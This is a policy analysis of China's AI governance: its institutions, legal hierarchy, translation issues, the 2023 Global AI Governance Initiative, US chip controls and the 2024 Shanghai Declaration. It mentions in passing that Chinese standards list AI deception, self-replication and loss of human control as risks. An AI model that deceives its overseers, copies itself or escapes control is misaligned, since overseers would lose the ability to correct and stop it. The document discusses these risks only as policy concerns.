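# Chinese National AI Governance Thinking: Official Initiatives, Tsinghua Reports and the State's Approach to Frontier AI Risk

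## How China makes AI policy and what its key terms mean

China governs artificial intelligence (AI) through Communist Party directives, general laws on data and networks, rules for particular AI services, technical standards, and proposals to other governments. It has no single AI law. Since 2017 the state has promoted AI as a source of growth and national power, and since 2021 it has regulated AI services in some detail, mainly to keep control of what people read and see online. More recently, officials have also begun to write about frontier AI risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Such harm would come chiefly through cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Analysts disagree about how far officials have acted on this concern. Their answers depend a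 good deal on which documents they read, who issued them and how translators translated the Chinese.

### Who does what

China has parallel Party and government bodies, but the Party holds the real power, which it exercises through commissions above the ministries and committees inside them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, starts from this point in the most useful recent overview of the system, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the US–China summit of May 2026. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, sets the overall direction. But Sheehan's earlier paper, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), found little sign that Xi personally managed AI rules. State media had not credited him with directing them, and many provisions originated with think tanks and academics.

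The State Council, roughly a cabinet, issues the large development plans, including the 2017 national AI plan and the 2025 "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. The National People's Congress, the legislature, passes laws. Lower-level agencies issue nearly all the rules specific to AI.

The most important of these for companies is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has drafted most of the binding rules and runs the filing and testing of models before launch. It is also the office of a Party commission that Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. Its main field is online censorship. According to Sheehan, it has turned to AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of AI agents only in the past two years or so. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, has coordinated AI policy across ministries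 since ChatGPT appeared, though the leadership never announced this role and outsiders do not know how well the coordination works.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial uses of AI, co-signs CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them. The Ministry of Science and Technology led work on the early plans and ethics documents. Since a reorganisation in 2023, it has advised the leadership on broader scientific questions and been less involved in domestic rules. The Foreign Ministry handles AI diplomacy, and its Department of Arms Control coordinates the ministry's work on AI.

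Experts outside the ministries proper do much of the drafting. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under CAC's guidance and has recently added a working group on AI safety and security. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a podcast conversation from May 2026, identifies the working group's leader as Zhou Bowen, who heads Shanghai AI Lab. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank inside MIIT that also tests models. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey from late 2024, lists three state-backed laboratories that have done some safety research: Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peng Cheng Lab. Among universities, it singles out Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which studies policy and holds meetings with foreigners.

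Scholars have more influence on AI policy in China than in Washington, and technology executives have less. In Sheehan's description, a change such as the arrival of ChatGPT creates a problem, Party ideology determines what kind of problem it is, academics, journalists and companies debate remedies, and the bureaucracy turns some of them into rules, with much back and forth along the way. Companies do have some influence. Tencent popularised the phrase "deep synthesis" in place of the politically toxic "deepfakes", and the phrase was later used in the title of a regulation.

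### Which texts bind whom

English-language readers encounter everything these bodies publish as "Chinese AI policy", but the consequences of ignoring a text range from a ban to nothing. The table ranks the main kinds of text by how binding they are.

| Kind of text | Example | What happens if someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Party directive | Third Plenum Decision, July 2024 | Officials answer for it within the Party; companies feel it only through later rules |
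| Law | Cybersecurity Law, with an AI article added in 2025 | Penalties where the law sets specific duties; the AI article sets no detailed ones |
| Departmental rule | Interim Measures on generative AI services, 2023 | A public service cannot lawfully launch, and CAC can act against it |
| Mandatory standard | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content | Nobody may sell or provide the product or service; liability follows |
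| Recommended standard | Basic requirements for generative AI services, 2025 | No penalty as such, but possible trouble with CAC's filing |
| Guidance framework | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024 | Nothing directly |
| Diplomatic initiative | Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Nothing; other governments may decline it |
| Think-tank report | CAICT's 2025 report on AI safety and security | Nothing |

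Party directives carry the most political weight. They have no place in the legal hierarchy, which descends from the Constitution through laws and State Council regulations to departmental and local rules, according to China Justice Observer's *What's Chinese Legal System?* (2020). State bodies still act on them. In 2024, the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee, adopted a Decision setting out a broad reform programme. The next day, the Party group in charge of the legislature's standing committee met to study the Decision and told its staff to start on the legislative work it required, according to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024).

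A document's title is a poor guide to its legal force. "Measures" and "provisions" may be State Council regulations or departmental rules. Library of Congress' *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2014) advises checking who signed the order, since the Premier signs for State Council regulations and a minister signs for departmental rules. A text with no signed order is probably a "regulatory document", which lacks the force of law and usually has a title such as "notice" or "opinions". CAC, NDRC and MIIT issued their joint text on AI agents as "opinions" in May 2026.

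Most of the detail in China's AI policy is in its standards. MIIT counted nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). Under the *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which AppInChina provides in English, companies must follow mandatory standards, while the state only "encourages" the use of recommended ones. Articles 25, 36 and 37 bar anyone from making, selling, importing or providing products or services that fail mandatory standards, and offenders face civil liability, a mark on their credit record and, in criminal cases, prosecution.

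In practice the distinction is less sharp. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, an overview by lawyers, explains that regulators often refer to recommended standards when they judge whether a company has complied with the law. A developer also needs CAC's approval before offering a generative model to the public, so a recommended standard can decide whether a product launches. However, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the 2025 standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, doubted that its stricter measures were enforceable amid fierce competition.

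TC260's framework is voluntary, like the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expect the Chinese system to turn such guidance into binding requirements much faster. They have some evidence for this. Four months after the framework's first edition, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and the content-labelling standards were in effect by October 2025.

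Concerns raised in a lower-ranking document can also be dropped from a higher-ranking one. In February 2024 TC260 issued a technical document that advised developers to watch for "long-term risks" such as deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but included no tests for them. The committee then began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard. *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024) points out that the first draft, in May, left those risks out. Such changes between ranks are better evidence of whether worry about frontier AI has become policy than the wording of any one text.

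Think-tank reports aren't binding, but policy wording often begins in them. CAICT's 2025 report had four authors, whose affiliations included MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, the Leiden scholar Rogier Creemers explains that in such reports, experts close to the state study a new technology, identify its benefits and dangers, and recommend what regulators should do.

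### Anquan, development and control

The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so the translation can change what a policy appears to be about. In the Third Plenum Decision, the Party leadership resolved to build a supervision system for AI anquan. The official English version has "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", while Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) has "AI security supervision system". The official wording suggests a body like an aviation safety authority, while Bloomberg's could equally describe police work. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, inferred the meaning from context. The clause follows food and drug safety and biosafety in a passage on disasters and public emergencies, and a separate section covers content produced by generative AI. Sheehan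 concluded that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind, not censorship, though which threats remained unclear.

The official English title of TC260's February 2024 document begins "Basic security requirements", but CSET's translators preferred "safety" because the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate sabotage (see the note in CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*). Both words mislead a little, because "security requirements" suggests defence against hackers and "safety requirements" suggests tests for dangerous behaviour. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that the standard that took effect in November 2025 lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Many translators now decide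 case by case or write "safety/security".

Anquan is also half of a Party formula, "development and security", which holds that economic and technological growth and the prevention of danger must advance together. The formula favors speed over caution more than a foreign reader might assume, because the Party counts backwardness as a danger too. Sheehan notes that Chinese policy advisers like to repeat that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. On that reasoning, a rule that badly slowed Chinese laboratories would be a security problem. The formula still shapes new policy. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes the May 2026 opinions as the usual dual track of faster development and stronger security.

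"Control" also has more than one meaning. When Xi said in 2018 that China must make AI safe (or secure), reliable and controllable, the context suggests he was concerned more with national security and sovereign control over the technology than with machines escaping their operators. The second edition of TC260's framework uses "loss of control" in connection with knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which terrorists might obtain through AI. It separately covers humans losing control of advanced AI systems, the sense that matters most in debates about frontier AI.

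### From the 2017 plan to early 2023

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 set the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030. It dealt mostly with industry but included a rough timetable for regulation. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese leaders at the time thought of AI as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation, and did not foresee generative models. The Ministry of Science and Technology, probably the plan's main author, had an expert committee that published eight governance principles in June 2019, including privacy, safety and controllability, and "agile governance". In September 2021 the committee issued ethical norms stating that humans should keep control of AI and bear ultimate responsibility for it. Sheehan calls this the first hint that worries about frontier AI were entering policy,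 but the norms were non-binding and came from a single ministry's advisers. Some scientists gave blunter warnings that year, including Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Lab and the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI, who argued in a co-written paper that an AI able to improve itself would by default end in catastrophe.

Binding rules grew out of the Party's concern about algorithms choosing what people read, which had led it to turn against ByteDance's news apps in 2017. In December 2020 the Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and CAC and other agencies issued the first rule in December 2021. It created a registry in which developers file details of their algorithms, together with a self-assessment of anquan. The rule on deep synthesis followed on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. CAC officials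 soon considered it inadequate, and in April 2023 they published a draft rule for generative AI that required both training data and output to be "true and accurate". No chatbot could reliably meet that requirement, and the final version was far less restrictive. The assessments under these rules dealt with political content and citizens' economic and social rights, and hardly covered extreme risks. Ng suggested, though, that regulators could add a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons to the self-assessment if they came to care about that risk.

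### Weighing the evidence

Official English translations are useful, but they are aimed at foreigners. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes is called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English. Its Chinese name, also given by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), is closer to "AI development and safety research network", which puts development first. When leading Chinese AI companies signed a safety pledge in December 2024, the English text translated the single word anquan as "safety and security". China Media Project argues that Western analysts read too much agreement into that pledge, since ten of its seventeen signatories also contributed to CAC standards that put political security first. The warning is fair, but it does not settle what the companies think about catastrophic risk, because a firm can censor its chatbot to comply with the law and still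 worry about losing control of a model.

Much of the English-language reporting comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise. Ng works there and drew on its report *State of AI Safety in China*; *Chinese AISI Counterparts* used Concordia's publications as one of three sets of English sources in its search for relevant institutions. Concordia also takes part in the work it covers. In March 2024, it and CAICT jointly invited organisations to submit examples of good practice in managing frontier AI risk. This involvement gives Concordia access few foreigners have, but also an interest in portraying the field as busy and growing. Its accounts are most reliable on what a document contains and who signed it, and a second source is useful for judging how seriously officials take the danger.

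Sheehan, the other main guide for English readers, relies partly on private conversations and calls parts of the 2026 map of the bureaucracy informed speculation. In September 2025 Sheehan asked people involved in the second edition of TC260's framework what its new passages on misuse and loss of control meant for policy. They replied that the subject was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it.

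## The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023

The Global AI Governance Initiative is a short, non-binding statement of how China wants the world to govern AI. Xi Jinping announced it in Beijing on 18 October 2023, and later Chinese proposals build on it. It has three introductory paragraphs and eleven proposals. *AI Safety in China #4*, a Concordia AI newsletter from that autumn, called it the most comprehensive document China had yet issued on international AI governance.

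### From a Belt and Road speech to a UN document

Xi announced the Initiative at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (Xi, 2023), set out eight steps in support of the programme, starting with railways and shipping, and gave the Initiative one sentence in the fifth, on science and technology. Xi also opposed unilateral sanctions, economic coercion, decoupling and supply chain disruption. The text of the Initiative connects these complaints with AI, though Xi's speech did not.

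The same day, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, linked the initiative to Xi's three earlier global initiatives, on development, security and civilisation, and listed its "core components": people-centred development, equality between countries and opposition to exclusive groups, testing according to risk, discussion of an international institution at the UN, and help for developing countries. The list left out national sovereignty and the sentence on keeping AI under human control.

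Xi launched the Initiative himself, which gave it a high rank. The political scientist Naoko Eto points out in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *How AI fits into China’s raft of global initiatives* that Xi presented all four global initiatives in person at international conferences. By contrast, Wang Yi, then foreign minister, launched a data security initiative in 2020, and Chinese officials rarely mentioned it afterwards.

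Five days after the speech, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023). The UN published it on 30 October as General Assembly document A/78/565. Circulation puts a text on the record without a vote, so it does not indicate that other governments agreed. Zhang filed the letter under five agenda items, including the convention that bans biological weapons, although the Initiative does not mention such weapons.

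Huang's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a close reading from 2023, traces some of the Initiative's wording to a position paper on AI ethics that China submitted in Geneva in November 2022. Huang thinks most of that paper could have come from an American organisation, but China also used it to call for regulation suited to "national conditions" and to complain about "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technology. Zhang repeated both points to the Security Council in July 2023.

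### What the proposals contain

The English text of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) begins with people-centred development. China proposes that AI should increase human wellbeing and help with climate change and biodiversity, "on the premise of ensuring social security". Here "social security" translates *shehui anquan* (社会安全), which means the safety or security of society, not pensions, and can easily extend to public order.

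The next principle is that AI suppliers should respect the sovereignty of the countries they serve and obey their laws. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". Huang compares this passage with the fears of losing control that Chinese policymakers voiced after ChatGPT appeared, though Western readers may think of Russian or Chinese influence campaigns. Huang also notes that sovereignty had become a principle in its own right, whereas in July Zhang had spoken only of fitting rules to each country's conditions.

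On military AI, China makes only a mild request in the Initiative, asking all countries, "especially major countries", to adopt a "prudent and responsible attitude". In July, Zhang had told the UN Security Council that the world must ensure "autonomous machine killing does not occur" (*Maintenance of international peace and security*, 2023), but the Initiative contains no such line. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) reports that China also declined to endorse a blueprint for military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and that both China and the United States stayed out of a joint declaration at a later summit in Spain.

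The equal-rights proposal is the most political. It would give every country the same right to develop and use AI, regardless of size, strength or political system. China calls for shared AI knowledge and open-source technology. It opposes "drawing ideological lines", forming "exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and disrupting supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

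The proposals on regulation are less contentious. China recommends a system for testing AI by level of risk, together with tiered and category-based management, which means regulating systems according to their risk and use. It also wants laws to protect privacy, safeguards against bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender, and ethics reviews of research. That month, according to Concordia AI, the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other departments finalised domestic rules requiring ethics committees at institutions that work in sensitive fields. The initiative also encourages the use of AI to prevent AI risks.

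China favours making international rules by consensus, with wide participation, a "gradual approach" and "full respect" for differences between countries' policies. Consensus protects weak countries from rules they had no part in writing, but it also lets any government, including China's, block a rule it dislikes. In the Initiative's final proposal, China calls for a stronger voice for developing countries, aid to help them catch up, and discussion of an international AI institution within the UN framework.

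The Chinese original, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, is harsher in several places than the English text that diplomats circulated in New York.

| Official English | Closer to the Chinese | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "strictly abide by their laws" | strictly abide by their laws and accept their legal jurisdiction | Foreign suppliers would answer to local courts and regulators |
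| "using AI technologies for the purposes of manipulating public opinion" | exploiting an advantage in AI technology to manipulate public opinion | The charge falls on countries that lead in AI |
| "obstruct other countries from developing AI" | maliciously obstruct other countries' AI development | The charge includes bad intent |
| "disrupting the global AI supply chain" | maliciously cutting off the global AI supply chain | The wording fits a deliberate embargo |

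### The American chip controls

China names no country in the Initiative, but its complaints about supply chains fit the United States closely. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export to China the advanced chips used to train AI and the equipment for making them. It also barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that China used the technology for weapons of mass destruction, military planning and human rights abuses, including surveillance of its own citizens.

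The department tightened these rules on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi's speech. The first version had covered only chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had responded by selling Chinese customers chips with slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes the new version, which dropped the connection-speed test and added a limit on performance density, or computing power relative to chip size. The International Business Times named Nvidia's A800 and H800 among the products affected. Chinese-owned companies now needed a licence to buy controlled chips anywhere in the world, and the department added 13 Chinese entities to its trade blacklist.

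"Unilateral coercive measures" is the usual term at the UN for sanctions that a state imposes without Security Council approval, and Chinese officials apply it to export controls. "Technological monopolies" most plausibly refers to American dominance in advanced chips and chipmaking tools. "Ideological lines" may be an answer to American officials who justified the controls partly by political values. One said in the 2022 announcement that US technological leadership was "about values as well as innovation".

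"Exclusive groups" is a broader phrase. It covers American efforts to bring allies into the chip controls, and it could also cover the G7, whose members were then drafting their own AI rules. In the UN record of the July meeting, Zhang accused "certain developed countries" of building small clubs to preserve their technological hegemony. In China's own English version, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), he blamed "a certain developed country", which can only be the United States.

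State media made the connection openly. The headline of Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023), published on launch day, contrasted the Initiative with a "US blockade", and the article immediately went on to discuss the previous day's rules. Global Partners Digital (2023), a civil society group, also noted the timing. The timing doesn't show that the new rules prompted the Initiative, because officials must have prepared it earlier. The Geneva paper is better evidence of the link, because China used it to complain of malicious obstruction in November 2022, a month after the first controls.

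### Frontier risk

One sentence in the Initiative bears directly on loss of control. It asks research and development organisations to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and to build trustworthy technology that people can review, monitor and trace. The Chinese phrase (人类控制) means control by human beings, which avoids the double meaning of "controllable". The Initiative does not define the three verbs, but on an ordinary reading, an outsider should be able to inspect a system, watch it at work and find out afterwards where a harmful result came from.

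The same proposal calls for more explainable and predictable AI. Another calls for countries to prevent misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. Concordia AI took the reference to terrorists as a sign that China might want to share information about such misuse internationally. Huang saw a resemblance to British and American plans for testing models and managing risk, and hoped that focusing narrowly on shared dangers would let democracies work with China without compromising on ethics.

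Yet Zhang had been much more specific at the Security Council three months earlier. He warned of AI running away "like a wild horse", said that humans must be able to press a pause button at critical moments, and urged leading companies to avoid developing technologies that might have serious negative consequences. The Initiative includes none of this. The different audiences may explain the difference, since Zhang was addressing a body concerned with war and peace, while Xi was addressing countries that wanted investment.

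The Initiative mentions terrorists but not the attacks they might carry out with AI, and it contains nothing about cyberattacks or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It recommends testing by "AI risk levels" without defining the levels or specifying which capabilities would put a model in the highest one. Developers "should" keep AI under control, but the Initiative does not require them to report accidents, submit models for testing or stop training. It also gives no one responsibility for checking whether governments and companies follow its recommendations.

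Prominent Chinese scientists were already discussing stronger measures than those in the Initiative. That autumn, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University helped convene a meeting in England whose joint statement called for governments to register models above a capability threshold, require outside audits and agree on red lines that would trigger a shutdown. Eto finds the Initiative short and lacking in depth, but so are most diplomatic statements of principle, and readers would not expect one to set test thresholds. Its failure to name any catastrophic danger is harder to excuse, because one more sentence would have been enough. Two years later, in a paper for a UN commission on science and technology, China (2025) reprinted the Initiative unchanged, though it attached a newer action plan with proposals for sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies.

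### Does sovereignty shield censorship?

Wang gives the fullest version of this criticism. At home, China's rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and block content that the Party considers subversive. Abroad, China proposes that AI services obey the law of whichever country they operate in, and makes no commitment to free expression or access to information. Wang argues that if other governments accept this, state authority will take precedence over international human rights standards. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI’s Future*, Chinese officials made similar arguments about the internet under the name "cyber sovereignty" and now use that framework against American "hegemony" in AI.

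The text largely supports Wang's reading. The phrase "human rights" does not appear in it. China refers instead to "the rights and interests of humanity", and lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values without attaching any obligation to them. The Geneva paper of 2022 did discuss human rights and basic freedoms. The Initiative offers individuals some protection for their privacy and against bias, but the equal rights to develop and use AI belong to countries. Nothing in it gives citizens grounds to object if their government censors a chatbot.

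The sovereignty clause gave China no new power. CAC was already regulating chatbots, and most governments expect foreign companies to obey local law. On paper, the clause also binds Chinese companies abroad, including in countries that protect speech or privacy more strongly than China does. Its practical use to Beijing is that officials can cite it to dismiss foreign criticism of Chinese censorship as interference in domestic affairs. Eto expected them to defend China's AI rules this way.

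Wang's claim that China pays little attention to non-state actors is less convincing. In the Initiative, China invites companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals to take part in governing AI, and later encourages "multiple stakeholders" to participate. But the Initiative gives them no vote, and it still bases international agreement on respect for national policies.

Chinese practice conflicts with other parts of the text. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian think tank ASPI, covers the use of language models to monitor and control public opinion in ethnic minority languages, which is hard to reconcile with a pledge against ethnic discrimination. ChinaTalk, which published Huang's essay, noted that China's call for open-source AI was awkward when CAC had just blocked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Wang also cites tests in which a Ugandan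 chatbot built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. This is close to the kind of foreign effect on public opinion that China says it opposes, though it doesn't prove a deliberate influence campaign.

### Equal rights and access to chips

Critics also say that China presents its own dispute over chips as a cause for all developing countries. Chinese officials answer that access is itself a question of fairness. Liu Bochao, an official at the industry ministry, told a seminar in Beijing that common development comes first, because countries that meet barriers and mistrust while developing AI will not trust each other enough to govern it together (Global Times, *China-proposed Global AI Governance Initiative receives positive feedback*, 2023). In *China's vision for global AI governance*,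 Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua's I-AIIG, concedes that every country has legitimate security concerns but argues that governance must not become a tool of "technological containment", and that chip controls and limits on computing access are creating new digital divides.

This argument has some merit. Countries without advanced chips cannot train leading models, and American officials extended the 2023 licence requirements beyond China to other countries under a US arms embargo. Rich countries also dominated AI rule-making in 2023. The interest China shares with poorer countries can be real even if China also gains from it.

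Still, the two sides sharing this interest would not gain equally from an end to export controls. At the Security Council meeting in July 2023, one delegate listed data, computing power, electricity, skills and infrastructure as resources that countries hold unevenly, and ending the controls would do little about most of these. China would benefit most because it has the engineers, power supply and companies to put the best chips to use straight away. Liu and Xiao also do not address the American claim that Chinese forces and police would use the chips. China's text contains no security exception to equal access, and it leaves open whether an equal right to develop AI obliges anyone to sell the means of doing so.

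Chinese leaders have continued to make this argument. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* (2026) reports that Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI in Shanghai in July 2026, and objects that Beijing itself treats trade, data and rare earths as security matters. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does not settle whether any particular American control is justified.

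### Reception and the UN institution

CAC official Gao Lin told the Beijing seminar in November 2023 that some developing countries had praised the emphasis on fairness and did not want a few rich countries to decide the rules. Gao did not name them, but firmer evidence of support came later. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution linking AI with sustainable development and sovereignty. In 2025 the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian bloc that includes China and Russia, endorsed an "equal right" to develop and use AI. But Basu (2026) finds in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that developing countries have not fully accepted Beijing's vision. Many use Chinese products and attend Chinese seminars while seeing value in liberal norms and human rights safeguards.

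China also aligned itself with the UN, where developing countries have far more weight than in the G7. Basu suspects that Beijing favours the UN because it increasingly believes it can control the organisation, but offers no direct evidence. China's commitment was cautious. It supported "discussions" about establishing an institution without saying whether the new body should set standards, inspect laboratories or distribute aid, and Concordia AI could not tell what sort of body China had in mind. In its 2025 action plan, China backed two modest UN mechanisms, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. In July 2026, it founded its own World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with 29 founding signatories.

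## The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024

The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance is a short, non-binding statement of principles. Chinese officials released it on 4 July 2024 at the opening of the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual trade fair and policy forum in Shanghai. Much of it repeats the 2023 Initiative in friendlier terms, but it omits the line about keeping AI under human control. A good deal of it is about helping developing countries acquire AI, the subject of a Chinese resolution that the UN General Assembly had adopted three days earlier.

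Premier Li Qiang, the head of government, addressed about 1,000 people at the opening ceremony, including the president of Brazil's Supreme Court and the head of the UN's industrial development agency. *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), the official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists his three proposals. Li first proposed cooperating on innovation through joint research, cross-border data flows, free trade in equipment and stable supply chains. He then called for "inclusive development", meaning a non-discriminatory environment for AI, help for developing countries, and cheap services for small businesses and the public. Finally, he wanted countries to align their strategies, rules and technical standards and set up an international mechanism open to all, so that AI stays "safe, reliable, and controllable". Taken literally, free trade in equipment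 would mean ending the American chip controls, though the summary does not mention them.

### Who "we" are

Every paragraph of the English text of the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) begins with "We", and the text contains many agreements, resolutions and commitments. However, the version posted by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office does not list any signatories. The Bletchley Declaration, from a British summit on AI safety eight months earlier, named the governments that had agreed to it.

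Chinese accounts differ on whose text the Declaration was. The Foreign Ministry says the conference "issued" it. China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) describes the event as "adopting" it, while the same newspaper's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) credits the city. Zhu (2024), in *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI*, reported that Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary, released it and that it represented "China's stance". Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024) also treats it as China's own statement and adds that attendees "widely endorsed" China's proposal. None of these accounts names a drafter, describes a vote or lists the governments that agreed. The headline of New Atlas' *World AI Conference* (2024) went further than the Chinese press by announcing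 that the United States and China agreed humanity must come first, but the Declaration does not record any American agreement.

The list of hosts is a better guide to the declaration's standing. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2024) names nine, including the Foreign Ministry, CAC, NDRC, MIIT and the city government. The declaration almost certainly had central approval, since it was released under those names and the Foreign Ministry then published it on its own website. It still ranks below the Initiative, which Xi announced in person. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) reports that ministers and officials from more than 30 countries attended a roundtable at the conference, but their attendance does not show that their countries signed the declaration.

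China used the same arrangement a year later, when it released a global action plan under the conference's name rather than the central government's. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 conference found no publicly identified government bodies responsible for carrying out that plan. The arrangement lets China publish something that sounds international without negotiating it. Cai (2024), in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, considers it an advantage that the Declaration does not restrict cooperation to members. But because the Declaration has no members, no government, including China's, breaks a promise by ignoring it.

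### The five parts

The longest part, on development, has seven paragraphs covering research in fields from healthcare to culture, shared research resources, technology transfer, "fair distribution of AI infrastructure", data, industrial uses such as logistics and mining, and training. The last two paragraphs restate the 2023 claims about equal rights, respect for national differences and obedience to local law, but in a milder tone. The phrases "exclusive groups", "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures" are replaced by a request to "avoid technical barriers", and the word "sovereignty" no longer appears.

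The declaration has five paragraphs on safety. The first covers data security and privacy. The second, on regulation, encourages countries to test AI according to its level of risk, set up ethics reviews and write laws that fit their national conditions, and it encourages industry to adopt "more timely and agile" norms of its own. Another paragraph covers hacking, malware, disinformation and the manipulation of public opinion. The remaining two cover the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals for "illegal activities", the theft of personal information, and ethical guidelines against misuse.

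These paragraphs do not mention loss of control, biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or any other catastrophic harm. The risk levels remain undefined, as they were in 2023. The list of risks is close to the one Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab gave in a keynote at the conference. Xinhua quoted Zhou on data leaks, privacy, copyright, disinformation, bias and jobs.

Others at the conference discussed worse dangers. On the day of the release, Wenhui Bao (2024), a Shanghai newspaper, covered a forum on how international cooperation could guard against "extreme risks" from rapid AI development. The next day, Concordia AI (2024) hosted a forum on frontier AI safety. In China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024), Zhou also complained that only 1 percent of investment went to AI safety.

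The declaration's section on governance supports a global mechanism with the UN as the "main channel", a stronger voice for developing countries, shared practices in testing and certification, and accountability for how people use AI. The section on the public proposes consultations and surveys to involve ordinary people in decisions, along with education about AI. The last section, on social well-being, lists uses of AI in environmental protection, healthcare, education and care for the elderly.

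Counting paragraphs slightly exaggerates the tilt toward development. Two of the governance paragraphs are about testing and accountability, and counting them as safety would give safety and development seven paragraphs each, although the two on well-being could equally count as development. The two parts differ more in the kind of commitment they contain. Under development, "we" will build platforms, transfer technology and train people, which a government could start doing immediately. The safety part relies more on laws, norms and guidelines that are still unwritten. The Declaration sets no deadline or budget and names no responsible body, although Cai credits it with "concrete strategies".

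### The missing line on human control

The Shanghai Declaration repeats, almost word for word, the Initiative's request for technology that people can review, monitor and trace, but omits the line asking developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The closest equivalent is a promise to use AI to prevent AI risks "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision". This gives people a role in one use of AI, whereas the Initiative's line applied to all AI and, through the word "always", to future systems too.

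Chinese leaders' statements in 2024 suggest that they were still worried about control of AI. Li called human control a red line at Davos in January, according to Concordia AI's review of the year. At WAIC, the science minister, Yin Hejun, said that AI must always be subject to human oversight. In September, the foreign minister told the UN that China was "making sure that AI is always under human control" (Wang, 2024, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*). That month TC260 published the first edition of its framework, which listed as risks that AI could help with biological weapons and that it could become uncontrollable, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*.

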